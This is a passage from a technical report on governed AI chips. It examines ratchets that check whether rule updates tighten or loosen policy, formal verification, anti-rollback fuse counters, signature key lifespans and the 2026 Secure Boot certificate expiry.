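A case from the same month involves code more like that in a governed chip. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw that the company found, with the help of an internal research model, in EDK II, the open-source project on which most server firmware depends. Anyone could have inspected the code during those 18 years, so publishing a design, as the flexHEG proposals recommend, doesn't ensure that someone will notice its mistakes. Anthropic expects that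 the fix could take months to reach machines in use, even though their owners have good reason to want it.

If approvers found a flaw in a baseline, publishing the repair would also show the flaw to users who want to exploit it. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) cites a Google report that attackers now use AI to work backwards from a security patch to the flaw it fixes. Users of ordinary software want to install the patch before attackers can exploit the flaw, but some users subject to a baseline are themselves the attackers and could decline to install the repair.

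The same Associated Press article also gives a reason to have a fallback. After an alert in October about flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, organizations hurried to patch their systems. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said this patching caused an outage at the National Security Agency on 17 November, when some systems failed to come back up. The agency referred to scheduled routine maintenance, and the government and the companies affected by other outages that month said there was no evidence that the outages were linked. One outage attributed to patching is weak evidence of how often hurried patches fail, but it shows what could happen to governed chips if their rulesets have short lifetimes. If a faulty ruleset 2 would not start and ruleset 1 had expired, a chip with a working baseline could at least continue at a reduced level while the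 approvers prepared a replacement.

This evidence does not measure how long a small, carefully checked piece of permanent code would stay secure. EDK II is far larger than a baseline needs to be, and designers could run the same AI tools on their own code before freezing it. But they could do this only before the freeze, while attackers could try again with each new AI model. Epoch AI estimates that chips stay useful at the frontier for roughly three or four years after their successors launch, and many would run existing models for longer. A baseline that had to manage cluster membership, exchange keys, meter traffic and recognize approved workloads would probably not stay free of serious flaws for that long. One that only turned off a chip's fast links would have a much better chance, but owners could then do little more than use each chip on its own.

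## Formal methods for checking the direction of a rule change

A ratchet that no update can remove needs permanent code that checks whether a new ruleset only loosens or only tightens the current one. The difficulty of this check depends on how the rules are written. Comparing two numbers is easy, but no method can correctly compare every pair of rulesets written as ordinary programs.

### Numbers and lists

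A change to a single cap on training compute is the easiest to check. In a few minutes, an auditor could read the code that compares the old and new values.

When a policy contains several numbers, the permanent code has to record whether a higher or lower value is tighter for each one. For example, a lower compute cap is tighter, and so is a longer delay on incoming data. The meaning of each number also has to stay fixed. If an update changed the cap's unit from FLOP to thousands of FLOP, the real cap would rise a thousandfold while the number stayed the same.

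A list can work as a ratchet if nobody can delete its entries. Adding to a list of allowed workloads loosens the rules, and adding to a list of forbidden ones tightens them. The chip checks that the new list begins with the entire old list. To save memory, it can store only the old list's length and hash, then hash that many entries from the start of the new list and compare the two hashes.

Allowed lists are easier to enforce than forbidden lists because they can identify each approved model by a hash of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Hashes would not work for a forbidden list, because an owner could give a model a new hash by changing a single weight. A useful forbidden list has to describe what a workload does, so enforcing it requires a program that can recognize that behavior.

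### Requiring both rulesets or accepting either

A chip can keep the old ruleset and run it alongside the new one, so it doesn't need to compare the two. Let N be the set of workloads that the new ruleset permits on its own.

- If both rulesets must permit a workload, the chip permits P(t) ∩ N, the workloads in both sets. This can never include anything the old ruleset forbade.
- If either ruleset is enough, the chip permits P(t) ∪ N, the workloads in at least one set. This always includes everything the old ruleset permitted.

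Both results hold even if nobody understands the new ruleset. The chip also doesn't have to reject a mixed update. Suppose ruleset 1 allows any run up to 10²⁶ FLOP, and ruleset 2 raises the cap to 10²⁷ but bans a risky training method. If the chip requires runs to satisfy both rulesets, the ban takes effect and the cap stays at 10²⁶. If it accepts runs that satisfy either one, the cap rises to 10²⁷ for other methods, and the risky method is still allowed up to 10²⁶.

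The main drawback is that old rulesets accumulate. With an update every 90 days, a chip would be running about 20 of them after five years, including every mistake the approvers had tried to correct. Expiry causes another problem when satisfying either ruleset is enough. If ruleset 1 stops counting once it lapses, approvers can tighten the rules by waiting, but if it counts forever, owners never need to install anything else.

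The method also assumes that a ruleset only returns yes or no. A new ruleset that could overwrite the old one's memory or send messages could do harm whatever it returned, so the chip would have to run each ruleset in isolation.

### Why no general check exists

Rice's theorem (1953) rules out a perfect comparison of arbitrary programs. It covers properties of what a program computes, rather than how it is written. Unless all programs have such a property or none do, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. "Permits nothing that ruleset 1 forbids" is a property of this kind.

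An example shows why. Suppose ruleset 1 forbids every workload of more than 10²⁶ operations. Take any program M, and write a new ruleset that handles each workload as follows:

1. Count the operations in the workload.
2. Run M for that many steps.
3. Permit the workload only if M has finished.

If M never finishes, the new ruleset permits nothing, so it is a tightening. If M finishes after *s* steps, the new ruleset permits every workload of at least *s* operations, including some that ruleset 1 forbids. A perfect checker could therefore determine, for every program M, whether it finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Requiring rulesets to always give an answer doesn't remove the problem, because the new ruleset already meets that requirement.

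A real chip has finite memory, so in principle a checker could try every case. But if it takes 1,000 bits to describe a workload, there are about 10³⁰¹ cases.

The theorem still allows a cautious checker that accepts an update only when it can establish the direction, though it will refuse some legitimate updates. Approvers could also attach a proof to each update. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical, so the chip would need only a small proof checker. Researchers have studied this idea, known as proof-carrying code, since the 1990s. The option used most in practice is to write the rules in a language too limited to express programs like the one above.

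### Amazon's policy comparisons

Amazon Web Services, the cloud computing company, compares access rules on a large scale. Its customers write policies that allow or deny actions on their data and machines. A tool called Zelkova translates these policies into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. To compare two policies, Zelkova checks for any request that one allows and the other denies.

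In 2023 Amazon began offering customers a check, based on this method, for whether a policy update grants new access. The customer submits the existing policy and the updated one, and the update passes unless it might allow something new. A tightening-only ratchet needs this test, and a loosening-only ratchet needs the same test with the two policies swapped. Neha Rungta, an Amazon researcher, reported in 2022 that Zelkova had grown from a thousand solver calls a day to a billion in five years.

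Amazon later designed a policy language, Cedar, to make such comparisons exact. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe a way to translate policies into problems that a solver can always decide, without missing any difference between two policies or raising false alarms. Cedar omits general loops and side effects to make this possible. In the paper's example, a to-do list application has one rule that lets everyone create lists and view the lists they own, and another that forbids interns from creating lists. When someone merges the two rules into one, the analysis finds a request that is no longer allowed, in which an intern tries to view a list they own. On the paper's example applications, each question took an average of 75.1 milliseconds to translate and solve.

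A compute cap would be easy to write in Cedar:

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"Train", resource)
when { context.totalExaflop <= 100000000 };
```

The cap here is 10²⁶ FLOP, written as 10⁸ exaFLOP because Cedar's 64-bit integers can't hold 10²⁶. Suppose ruleset 2 lowers the cap to 10⁷ exaFLOP. To test for tightening, the solver looks for a total that is at most 10⁷ and also more than 10⁸. None exists, so the update passes. To test for loosening, it looks for a total that is at most 10⁸ and more than 10⁷. It might return 5 × 10⁷, a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP that ruleset 1 permits and ruleset 2 forbids.

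A chip could check some updates without a solver. Cedar denies every request that no rule permits, and a "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule. An update that only adds "forbid" rules therefore can't loosen a policy, and one that only adds "permit" rules can't tighten it. The chip could check that an update only adds rules by confirming that all the old rules were still there.

However, *added* restrictions can fail silently. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error when it runs, so a faulty ban on a workload would leave it permitted. Cedar's validator catches most such errors in advance, and a governed chip would need to run it on every update.

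Amazon's experience is good evidence that software can compare realistic rules quickly, but weaker evidence that this would work for enforcement on a chip. Zelkova runs in Amazon's data centers for customers who want to know the answer, and an administrator can ignore a failed check. An SMT solver is also a large program to build permanently into a small secure processor. Some solvers can output a proof with their answer, so the solver could run elsewhere and the chip could check only the proof.

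Cedar would also use the `totalExaflop` value from the firmware that counts operations without checking it, so comparing policies would not detect an update that made the firmware overcount.

### Tightening-only mechanisms in daily use

Linux, the operating system on most servers, lets programs restrict themselves with seccomp filters. A filter is a short program that examines each request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, and returns an action for the kernel to take. A process can add filters but cannot remove them. The kernel runs all of a process's filters and applies the most restrictive action, so the combination permits only what every filter permits. Filters cannot contain loops, so each one finishes quickly.

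Google Chrome uses seccomp to limit the damage a malicious web page can do. The restrictions survive if the process starts another program, but they end with the process, so restarting the machine clears them all. An unrestricted parent process can also launch a new copy without them at any time.

OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, has a simpler mechanism called pledge. A program names the broad abilities it still needs, such as reading files, and the kernel kills it if it tries anything else. The program can give up more abilities later but can never regain them. The restrictions disappear when the program replaces itself with a different one, unless it has specified in advance what its replacement may do.

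Macaroons apply the same principle to credentials. Google researchers introduced them in 2014 as access tokens that any holder can restrict without contacting the issuer. The issuer has a secret key K and computes a tag for a credential with the identifier *id*:

s₀ = HMAC(K, *id*)

HMAC is a hash that depends on a key. To add a condition c₁, such as "only until Friday", the holder uses the old tag as the key for a new one:

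s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

The holder then passes on the credential with c₁ and s₁ but without s₀. The recipient can add further conditions in the same way but can't remove c₁, because that would require recovering s₀ from s₁. When someone presents the credential, the service recomputes the chain from K and checks every condition.

The original holder can escape the restriction by keeping a copy of the credential with s₀. Anyone who steals K can issue new credentials without conditions.

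Under this scheme, a regulator might give a data center an operating licence for all workloads, and the data center could give each customer a copy restricted to small jobs. But a ratchet on the chip itself has to withstand an owner who can restart the chip, reload its firmware and keep copies of old files, and none of these three mechanisms is meant to withstand all of those actions.

### Incomparable rulesets, new duties and targeted thresholds

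Even a perfect comparison of P(t) and P(t+1) can show that the two rulesets are incomparable, meaning that each permits something the other forbids. For example, suppose the current ruleset allows runs of up to 10²⁶ FLOP on up to 100,000 chips, and a proposed one allows runs of up to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on up to 50,000 chips. Only the proposed ruleset permits a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 50,000 chips, which would take about 116 days at the speed assumed in earlier sections. But it forbids a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 80,000 chips, which would take about 18 days and which the current ruleset permits.

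Either ratchet would reject this update, even if every owner and approver wanted it. Ranking rulesets by how many workloads they permit would be arbitrary, since a single banned workload may matter more to an owner than a thousand newly permitted ones.

An update can also leave the permitted computations unchanged but add a duty, such as reporting the chip's location and its owner's name before each run. Neither ratchet detects this change unless P includes the conditions attached to each computation.

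A policy comparison can include conditions by ranking the possible outcomes for each workload, from "blocked" (the tightest) to "permitted with a report" to "permitted". A loosening-only ratchet would reject any update that moved a workload toward "blocked". Seccomp already uses a similar ranking, which treats allowing and logging a request as more restrictive than simply allowing it. But the designers have to anticipate each duty. Cedar policies can only allow or deny, so the code for a reporting duty would sit elsewhere in the firmware, and a comparison of policies would not cover it.

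Comparing rulesets also cannot establish whether a rule is fair. Suppose chips made by countries A and B each sustain 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, while C's sustain a quarter of that, and C compensates with clusters four times as large. A new rule then limits every cluster to 50,000 chips. A and B can still complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 23 days, but C needs about 93 days. The rule names no country, and a tightening-only ratchet would accept it.

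A loosening-only ratchet would block that rule, but it would not block an exemption that favors some states. If an update doubled the compute cap only for clusters of up to 50,000 chips, nobody would lose anything, yet A and B could use the new permission four times as fast as C. To detect this bias, a checker would need reliable data on which chips each state owns, and the answer would change whenever someone built a data center.

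### The falling cost of machine-checked proofs

After choosing a comparison method, designers still need assurance that the permanent code implements it correctly. Testing can find mistakes but can't cover every possible update. In formal verification, engineers state a property of the code as a theorem, and a proof checker such as Rocq or Lean checks every step of the proof.

Formal verification used to take an enormous amount of labor. In the best-known example, verifying the 8,700 lines of code in seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

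Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program random inputs to try to make it crash. The project turned these tests into theorems stating that no input below a certain size could cause a crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 tests and inputs under 64 MB, and that the work took a few weeks.

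The proofs are about 180 million lines long, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the Russian technology news site OpenNET. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

Most of these theorems only rule out crashes. A ratchet could accept every update without crashing, so its designers would need a theorem about what the code does. Two other projects from late 2026 come closer to this. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the encryption code in the Signal messaging app, including that it authenticates the people communicating. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a teaching operating system with a kernel of 6,657 lines, in 102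 days. If both worked every day, that is about 0.6 person-years, or roughly a thirty-sixth of the human effort for seL4. The comparison is rough because the xv6 and seL4 projects proved different properties, and it leaves out the cost of running the AI.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that no program running on the xv6 kernel can corrupt the kernel's memory. A guarantee processor that runs old and new rulesets side by side would need a similar barrier around the permanent code and each ruleset.

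The update logic for a ratchet would probably be smaller than xv6, so the effort of a proof is no longer a good reason to ship it unverified. Proofs attached to individual updates are less practical. OpenNET gives an average of about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, which is a lot for a small secure processor to check. Outside auditors could check the proofs instead, but the chip would then depend on the auditors' signatures.

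### What the proof would leave unproved

For a loosening-only ratchet, the main theorem might be: "For every sequence of update files, if the chip replaces the ruleset that permits P(t) with one that permits P(t+1), then P(t) ⊆ P(t+1)." A chip that rejected every update would satisfy this theorem, so owners would also need one guaranteeing that the chip accepts valid updates. The xv6 proof doesn't include theorems of this second kind, because it covers what the system must never do but not whether it keeps making progress. The proof also doesn't show that one program can't leak data to another, which would matter to owners worried about surveillance.

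Any proof also depends on definitions that people have to check. Chaudhuri and colleagues' 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted definitions, including their model of the processor. If the definition of P left out reporting duties, a ratchet could let them through even though its proof contained no errors.

A proof also assumes that its model of the hardware is correct. Kaashoek and Zeldovich relied on the official formal model of RISC-V, an open processor design, and found a bug in it. Even a correct model describes a processor that executes every instruction as specified. The voltage attack that Petrie and Aarne describe violates that assumption, so a signature check can accept an invalid signature even if its code is correct. A proof could allow for certain faults, such as one skipped instruction, but only those the designers had included in the model.

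According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, formal verification should work well for firmware and for the logical design of the guarantee processor, but much less well for physical defenses such as the tamper-protected enclosure. A proof about the design also can't show that a factory built the chip as designed.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the chip's memory still holds the ruleset it last accepted. If an owner could restore an older copy of that memory, the ratchet would still perform the comparison correctly, but it would compare the update with an older ruleset.

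## Anti-rollback counters in specifications and shipped hardware

An owner who can put old data back onto a chip may be able to undo a policy update without defeating the ratchet or forging a signature. The acceptance check in Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode does not test a ruleset's age, so an owner who kept a copy of ruleset 1, with its cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, could reinstall it after ruleset 2 lowered the cap to 10²⁵.

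Petrie and Aarne list rollback protection among the features a guarantee processor should have, but omit it from their pseudocode. Adding it takes a few more lines and a small amount of memory that the owner can't restore to an earlier state.

### An extended acceptance procedure

Each image (a signed file of firmware or rules) now needs three more fields. `version` is its security version number, `new_min` is the minimum version number the chip should adopt once the image has been shown to work, and `expires` is the date the image lapses. The chip keeps its current minimum in `stored_min`.

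```
install(image, signatures):
    if accept(image, signatures, approvers, k) = REJECT:  return REJECT
    if image.version < stored_min:       return REJECT
    if image.new_min > image.version:    return REJECT
    if clock >= image.expires:           return REJECT
    store image in the spare slot, on trial
    return ACCEPT

start():
    for image in (trial image, active image):
        if image is missing or has failed its trial:   next
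        if its signatures are no longer valid:         next
        if image.version < stored_min:                 next
        if clock >= image.expires:                     next
        return run(image)
    return lockdown or baseline ruleset

trial_passed(image):
    make image the active image
    stored_min = max(stored_min, image.new_min)
```

The first line of `install` is the old *k*-of-*n* check. Suppose ruleset 2 has `version` 2 and `new_min` 2. Once ruleset 2 has passed its trial, the stored minimum is 2, and the chip refuses ruleset 1 no matter how many approvers signed it.

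The signatures have to cover the new fields, or an owner could relabel ruleset 1 as version 2. Leaving the fields unsigned is an easy mistake. Ban's *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot* describes how Arm's open-source firmware for small processors added a version counter to an existing file format. The format's protected header was almost full and the section at the end of the file was unprotected, so Ban proposed extending the protection to part of that section.

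The comparison also has to accept a version equal to the minimum. Otherwise, a chip that had just raised its minimum to 2 would not start ruleset 2. The line that compares `new_min` with `version` prevents a similar accident, in which an image sets a minimum higher than its own version. Petrie and Aarne say rollback protection requires a version greater than the stored value. Arm (2021), an early draft of a firmware update standard, requires "greater or equal" in one place and "greater" a few lines later.

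`expires` is a fixed date, so reinstalling an image doesn't give the owner more time. The guarantee processor would have to repeat the expiry check while the chip is running, because an owner could otherwise avoid it by never restarting the chip.

### Security versions and release versions

A developer changes the release version with every release, but changes the security version only to rule out all older releases. Ban recommends keeping the two separate so that owners can still go back to an earlier release with the same security version, for example when an update slows their machines.

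OpenTitan is an open-source design for a security chip. According to OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, the chip stores two copies of an early stage of its firmware and starts with the one that has the higher security version. If the security versions are equal, it picks the later release.

On a governed chip, the approvers would decide which rulesets share a security version. Every update that tightens the rules needs a new security version. If rulesets 1 and 2 shared one, for example, owners could return to the higher cap in ruleset 1. An update that only loosens the rules usually doesn't need a new one, because an owner who goes back to the stricter rules does no harm.

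The minimum can also lag behind the current version. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* gives the example of a release with version 10 and a minimum of 7, which lets the device return to versions 7 to 9. The specification is for Caliptra, an open-source security block that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia began developing together for use inside larger chips.

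### Trial runs before the minimum rises

If the minimum rose as soon as ruleset 2 arrived and ruleset 2 then failed to start, the chip would have no usable ruleset, because it wouldn't be allowed to return to the previous one. Arm's draft avoids this with two or more storage banks. The device writes the new firmware to a spare bank, starts from it, and stays in a trial state until it has accepted every new image. It must not raise its counters during the trial. If the new firmware repeatedly fails to start, the device goes back to the previous bank. If the trial succeeds, the counters rise during the next normal start.

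Ban gives the same advice for devices that can restore their previous firmware. A device that overwrites the old image can raise the counter as soon as the new image passes its signature check, because it has nothing to restore. Caliptra also raises the minimum version for its own core firmware as soon as the signature check passes, and CHIPS Alliance doesn't describe a trial run of the new firmware before that.

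A governed chip also needs a rule for who may declare the trial a success. In Arm's draft, software outside the device's secure area sends the message that accepts the new image. The owner of an AI chip would probably control that software, and could leave ruleset 2 on trial indefinitely or cancel the trial and return to ruleset 1. The guarantee processor would therefore have to test the image itself and limit the length of the trial. An owner could still sabotage the test, for example by cutting the power whenever it ran, and the chip would then stay on ruleset 1 until that ruleset expired.

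PSA Certified's *Implementing the 10 Security Goals*, a guide from a security certification scheme for connected devices, mentions that a remote management service could instead send the device a command to raise its minimum. This would take the decision away from the owner, but the chip would need to receive another signed message, which the owner could block.

### Storing the minimum

Ban lists the properties that Arm's architecture requires of a version counter. Only trusted code may raise it, and nothing may lower it. It must stop at its maximum instead of returning to zero, and keep its value without power for the life of the device.

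Fuses suit anti-rollback counters because a chip can burn them but never restore them. But they can't count in ordinary binary. Going from 3 (011) to 4 (100) would mean restoring two burned fuses, and a chip that only burned the new one would end up with 111, or 7. Designers instead use one fuse for each step, so a counter that has reached 4 has four burned fuses. Counting to 255 therefore takes 255 fuses, compared with eight bits of ordinary memory.

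CHIPS Alliance recommends using three fuses for each step and counting the step as burned if any of them reads as burned, because faulty fuses read as unburned much more often than as burned. A power cut during burning can't lower the count, and the chip finishes burning the fuses at the next start. Only the permanent boot code burns these fuses, and it does so before handing control to any firmware that an update could have changed, so an attacker who has taken over the running firmware can't use up the counter. On a part described in Microchip's *Anti-Rollback Counter*, however, firmware can burn the fuses.

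PSA Certified also lists on-chip flash memory, which is simple to use but not always available, and separate security chips that provide counters. Another option is replay-protected memory, a type of external flash whose controller shares a secret key with the processor. The processor authenticates each write with this key and includes the number of writes so far. The controller rejects writes with an old number, so an owner can't record a write and replay it later. When the processor reads the memory, it sends a new random number that the controller must include in its answer, which prevents the replay of old answers.

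This kind of memory could also close the gap left by the ratchet's proof. Petrie and Aarne suggest using a small secure memory to detect changes in a larger, less trusted one. A guarantee processor could keep a hash of its current ruleset in the secure memory and refuse to compare an update with any ruleset that doesn't match.

PSA Certified gives no measured speeds or wear limits for these memories, but rulesets change too rarely for either to matter much. Flash inside a chip is typically rated for at least 10,000 rewrites per cell, enough for one a day for 27 years. Usage meters need more frequent writes. If a chip saved its remaining licence allowance once a minute to avoid losing it in a power cut, it would reach 10,000 rewrites in a week, so it would need to spread the writes over many cells or save less often.

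A skilled attacker with physical access to a chip may be able to disrupt the version check or the memory that stores the counter, so a counter prevents rollback only as well as the chip resists tampering.

### Version fuses on Nvidia GPUs

Some public evidence about Nvidia's chips comes from nova-core, an open-source Linux driver. Nvidia engineer Courbot (2025) posted nova-core code for Ampere GPUs, which Nvidia launched in 2020. These GPUs contain small control processors called Falcons. The hardware verifies the signature on the Falcons' most trusted firmware, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*.

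The driver's *ga102.rs* file, in Debian's copy, reads a version fuse register for each piece of firmware and takes the position of the highest burned bit as the version. The register has 16 bits for this, so it can count to 16. In related code, copied on Radix Linux, one firmware file can contain several signatures with different versions, and the driver uses the fuse to choose between them. This is probably so that a GPU with a raised fuse accepts only signatures for the new version, which Nvidia's old firmware doesn't have.

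Owners can rewrite an open-source driver, so the protection must come from the hardware's signature check, not the driver. The code is good evidence that these GPUs have version fuses, but it doesn't show how often Nvidia has burned one or whether its newest data-center chips use the same scheme.

### Counter budgets

A fuse counter with *N* steps lasts *N*/*r* years if the minimum accepted version rises *r* times a year. The table applies this formula to counters in published designs and shipped parts.

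| Counter | Steps | One step a week | One a month | One every 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caliptra, optional counter for one component, example setting | 8 | 8 weeks | 8 months | 2.0 years |
| Nvidia Ampere, one piece of firmware | 16 | 16 weeks | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Caliptra, required minimum for its own firmware | 64 | 1.2 years | 5.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Caliptra, firmware fuses in the boot code documentation | 128 | 2.5 years | 10.7 years | 31.5 years |
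| Microchip | 255 | 4.9 years | 21.3 years | 62.8 years |

The 64 steps come from Caliptra's main specification, in which CHIPS Alliance expects vendors to use the feature "sparingly". CHIPS Alliance's documentation for Caliptra's boot code reserves 128 fuses for the firmware's security version. If each step uses three fuses for reliability, a 32-fuse counter can count only to 10.

OpenTitan has no such shortage. Its boot record is in flash and, according to OpenTitan's *Software APIs*, holds a separate minimum version for each of two firmware stages. A draft OpenTitan specification uses a 32-bit number for the later stage's minimum, which allows more than four billion steps.

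Suppose a governed chip stays in use for ten years and its approvers issue a ruleset monthly for the first year, while the firmware is new, and every 90 days after that. If every ruleset raised the minimum, the chip would use about 49 steps. Caliptra's 64 steps would leave about 15 for emergencies, but Ampere's 16 would run out near the end of the second year.

Most of these steps are avoidable. An expired ruleset is already unusable, so the approvers only need a step to block one that hasn't expired yet. This works only if the clock is trustworthy, because an owner who could turn it back could revive every expired ruleset that the stored minimum still allowed.

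Ordinary firmware has the same problem. In *Anti-rollback and Versioning*, slides for a meeting of Trusted Firmware developers, Badarkhe and Pandey (2022) proposed giving each release its own version number and raising the counter only for security-critical updates, so that other updates would not use it up.

When a Caliptra counter runs out, the device keeps enforcing the highest minimum version. Every later image must carry at least that version, and owners can move freely between those images. Approvers, or a thief with enough of their keys, could use up a governed chip's counter in one step by signing a ruleset with the highest possible minimum. The chip could limit how far the minimum rises at once, but a chip that had missed several updates would then need several steps to catch up. Caliptra has a separate fuse field that sets the highest security version a system manifest (its signed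 list of approved firmware) may carry, which might serve a similar purpose.

### Minimum versions in licences

An authority can also retire old rules without burning fuses by raising the minimum version in the operating licences that Petrie and Aarne propose. If the owner has never installed ruleset 2, the stored minimum would still allow ruleset 1, but the next licence would not.

A licence could be more precise than the counter by referring to the release version. For example, it could rule out release 1 and allow release 2, even if both had the same security version.

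This method is also reversible. If release 2 crashed during long training runs, the authority could lower the number in its next licences and let owners return to the earlier release. If the chip had burned a fuse instead, the approvers would have to sign a new image with a higher version. CHIPS Alliance points out that a mistaken increase is permanent and that only a new release can fix the problem.

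However, whoever signs licences gains control over rules that others approved. If a single regulator signed them, it could make ruleset 1 unusable even though A, B and C had agreed that it should last another two months. It could also require a version that didn't exist yet, which would stop the chip just as refusing a licence would. Requiring *k* approvers to sign any change to the minimum would prevent this, but it would slow the response to a dangerous flaw.

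### Protection for the signer

Rollback protection blocks a return to an older version whether that version was dangerous or only more permissive. Suppose ruleset 1 contains a flaw that lets outsiders steal a company's models, and ruleset 2 fixes it. The stored minimum version number stops an attacker from reinstalling ruleset 1. If ruleset 2 instead cuts the compute cap to almost nothing, the same check stops the chip's owner from going back to ruleset 1.

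The people who sign updates face no such limit. The counter compares only version numbers, so A, B and C could restore the contents of ruleset 1 at any time by signing them again as ruleset 3. They could also bring back a harsh rule that they had withdrawn. A signer can switch off some of Caliptra's checks by leaving the list of component versions out of the signed firmware, because the chip then skips its separate counters for individual components.

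Large buyers of computer hardware want some ability to return to earlier firmware. CHIPS Alliance calls support for this, alongside strong rollback protection, a "critical capability for hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest data centers. PSA Certified quotes guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, that some organizations may want this option in case an update disrupts important applications, while others may prefer to rule it out. These customers usually share the vendor's interest in secure firmware, but the owner of a governed chip may not, so approvers would have good reason to refuse that owner the same option.

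Rollback protection helps owners more when they hold the keys. In OpenTitan's draft, the chip's owner signs a configuration that sets the minimum version for the owner's firmware and can also reset that minimum. In one mode, the chip accepts a new configuration only if the same owner has signed it and its version is higher. Another mode also lets the owner return to an older configuration after unlocking the chip with a special key. In this design, the counter protects the owner from outsiders and, if the owner chooses, from anyone who steals one of the less important keys.

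Resale doesn't clear Caliptra's counters. A new owner inherits the existing minimum, including any increase the previous owner agreed to. On a governed chip, this would stop two companies from escaping a ruleset by selling their chips to each other, but it would also bind buyers who had no say in the increase.

### The lifespan of verification keys

A chip that checks signatures correctly will still accept forged ones if someone works out the private key. In RSA, a widely used signature method, each public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who recovers the primes can sign as the key's owner.

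In September 2026 Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit RSA challenge number with help from the AI model Claude, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). The record had been 829 bits from 2020 until that month. Weis said that many organizations with large fleets of GPUs could now break 1024-bit keys. The owners of governed AI chips would have this kind of hardware.

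Longer RSA keys are still far out of reach for this method. With the best published classical algorithm, the work needed to factor a number *N* grows roughly as

exp(1.92 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

By this formula, a 1024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit key, and a 3072-bit key takes about 10¹⁷ times as much as the 896-bit key.

Nvidia's recent chips seem to use keys of adequate length. In a message to other Linux developers, Tabi (2026) listed firmware signatures of 384 bytes for GH100, the chip in the H100, and 96 bytes for its successor, GB100. Tabi didn't name the signature methods, but these lengths fit RSA-3072 and ECDSA P-384 (an elliptic-curve method), respectively. A large enough quantum computer could break both methods.

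Newer designs therefore add signatures that should resist quantum computers. Caliptra pairs ECDSA P-384 with either ML-DSA-87, which relies on problems about high-dimensional grids, or LMS, which relies only on hash functions. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* pairs ECDSA with SLH-DSA, another hash-based method. If the chip requires both signatures, a forger has to break both.

The hash-based methods have practical drawbacks. An LMS key can sign only a fixed number of times, and the version in Caliptra's specification allows 32,768 signatures. That would last almost 90 years at one ruleset a day, but a regulator that issued a separate licence to each of 100,000 chips every day would use up the key in about eight hours. Restoring an LMS key from a backup is also dangerous, because a part of the key that has already been used may sign again, which can let others forge signatures. SLH-DSA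 avoids both problems, but its signatures are larger, and OpenTitan reserves 8 kB for each one. Adding three of these to a ruleset is no problem. With Petrie's embedded off-switches, however, each of 10,000 blocks needs its own signed licence, so the signatures alone would take up about 80 MB per chip.

A key can be replaced only if the chip's designers prepared for it. Caliptra's fuses hold a hash that covers several vendor keys, and other fuses can cancel up to four ECDSA keys, four ML-DSA keys and 32 LMS keys. This helps if someone steals one key. If someone breaks ECDSA itself, all four ECDSA keys fail, and the chip depends on its other signature method. The permanent boot code must already be able to check those signatures, since no update can add that ability later.

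On a flexHEG chip, the approvers could replace their keys by signing an update to the stored table, but they would have to do so before anyone broke the old ones, because a forger with *k* broken keys could also sign a replacement table. They would then have to raise the minimum version, or an owner could reinstall old firmware that still trusted the broken keys and use them to sign any ruleset.

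## What happened when certificates on deployed devices expired

No governed AI chip is in service, so none has run out of valid rules. The closest precedent comes from ordinary products whose certificates expired. A certificate is a signed file stating that a public key belongs to a named party or may be used for a particular purpose. It has an end date so that a stolen or cracked key does not stay trusted forever.

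A certificate's end date can work in two ways. In some systems, the signer can no longer use the key for new files after that date, but devices still accept the old ones. The largest recent expiry, of the certificates behind Secure Boot on Windows PCs, worked this way. In other systems, the device compares the date with a clock and rejects everything signed under the certificate once the date has passed. A ruleset with a lifetime also works this way.

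### The Secure Boot expiry of 2026

A PC's firmware holds a list of certificates that may sign startup software and a list of software that must not run. Nearly all Windows PCs have relied on the same few Microsoft certificates from 2011. TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft prepares to refresh Secure Boot's digital certificate* (2026) put the number of devices at more than 1 billion. Microsoft exempted only the Copilot+ PCs released in 2025. The dates come from Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025):

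| Certificate | Expired | What it signs |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA 2011 | 24 June 2026 | Changes to the allowed and forbidden lists |
| Microsoft UEFI CA 2011 | 27 June 2026 | Other companies' startup software, including firmware on add-in cards |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA 2011 | 19 October 2026 | The Windows boot loader |

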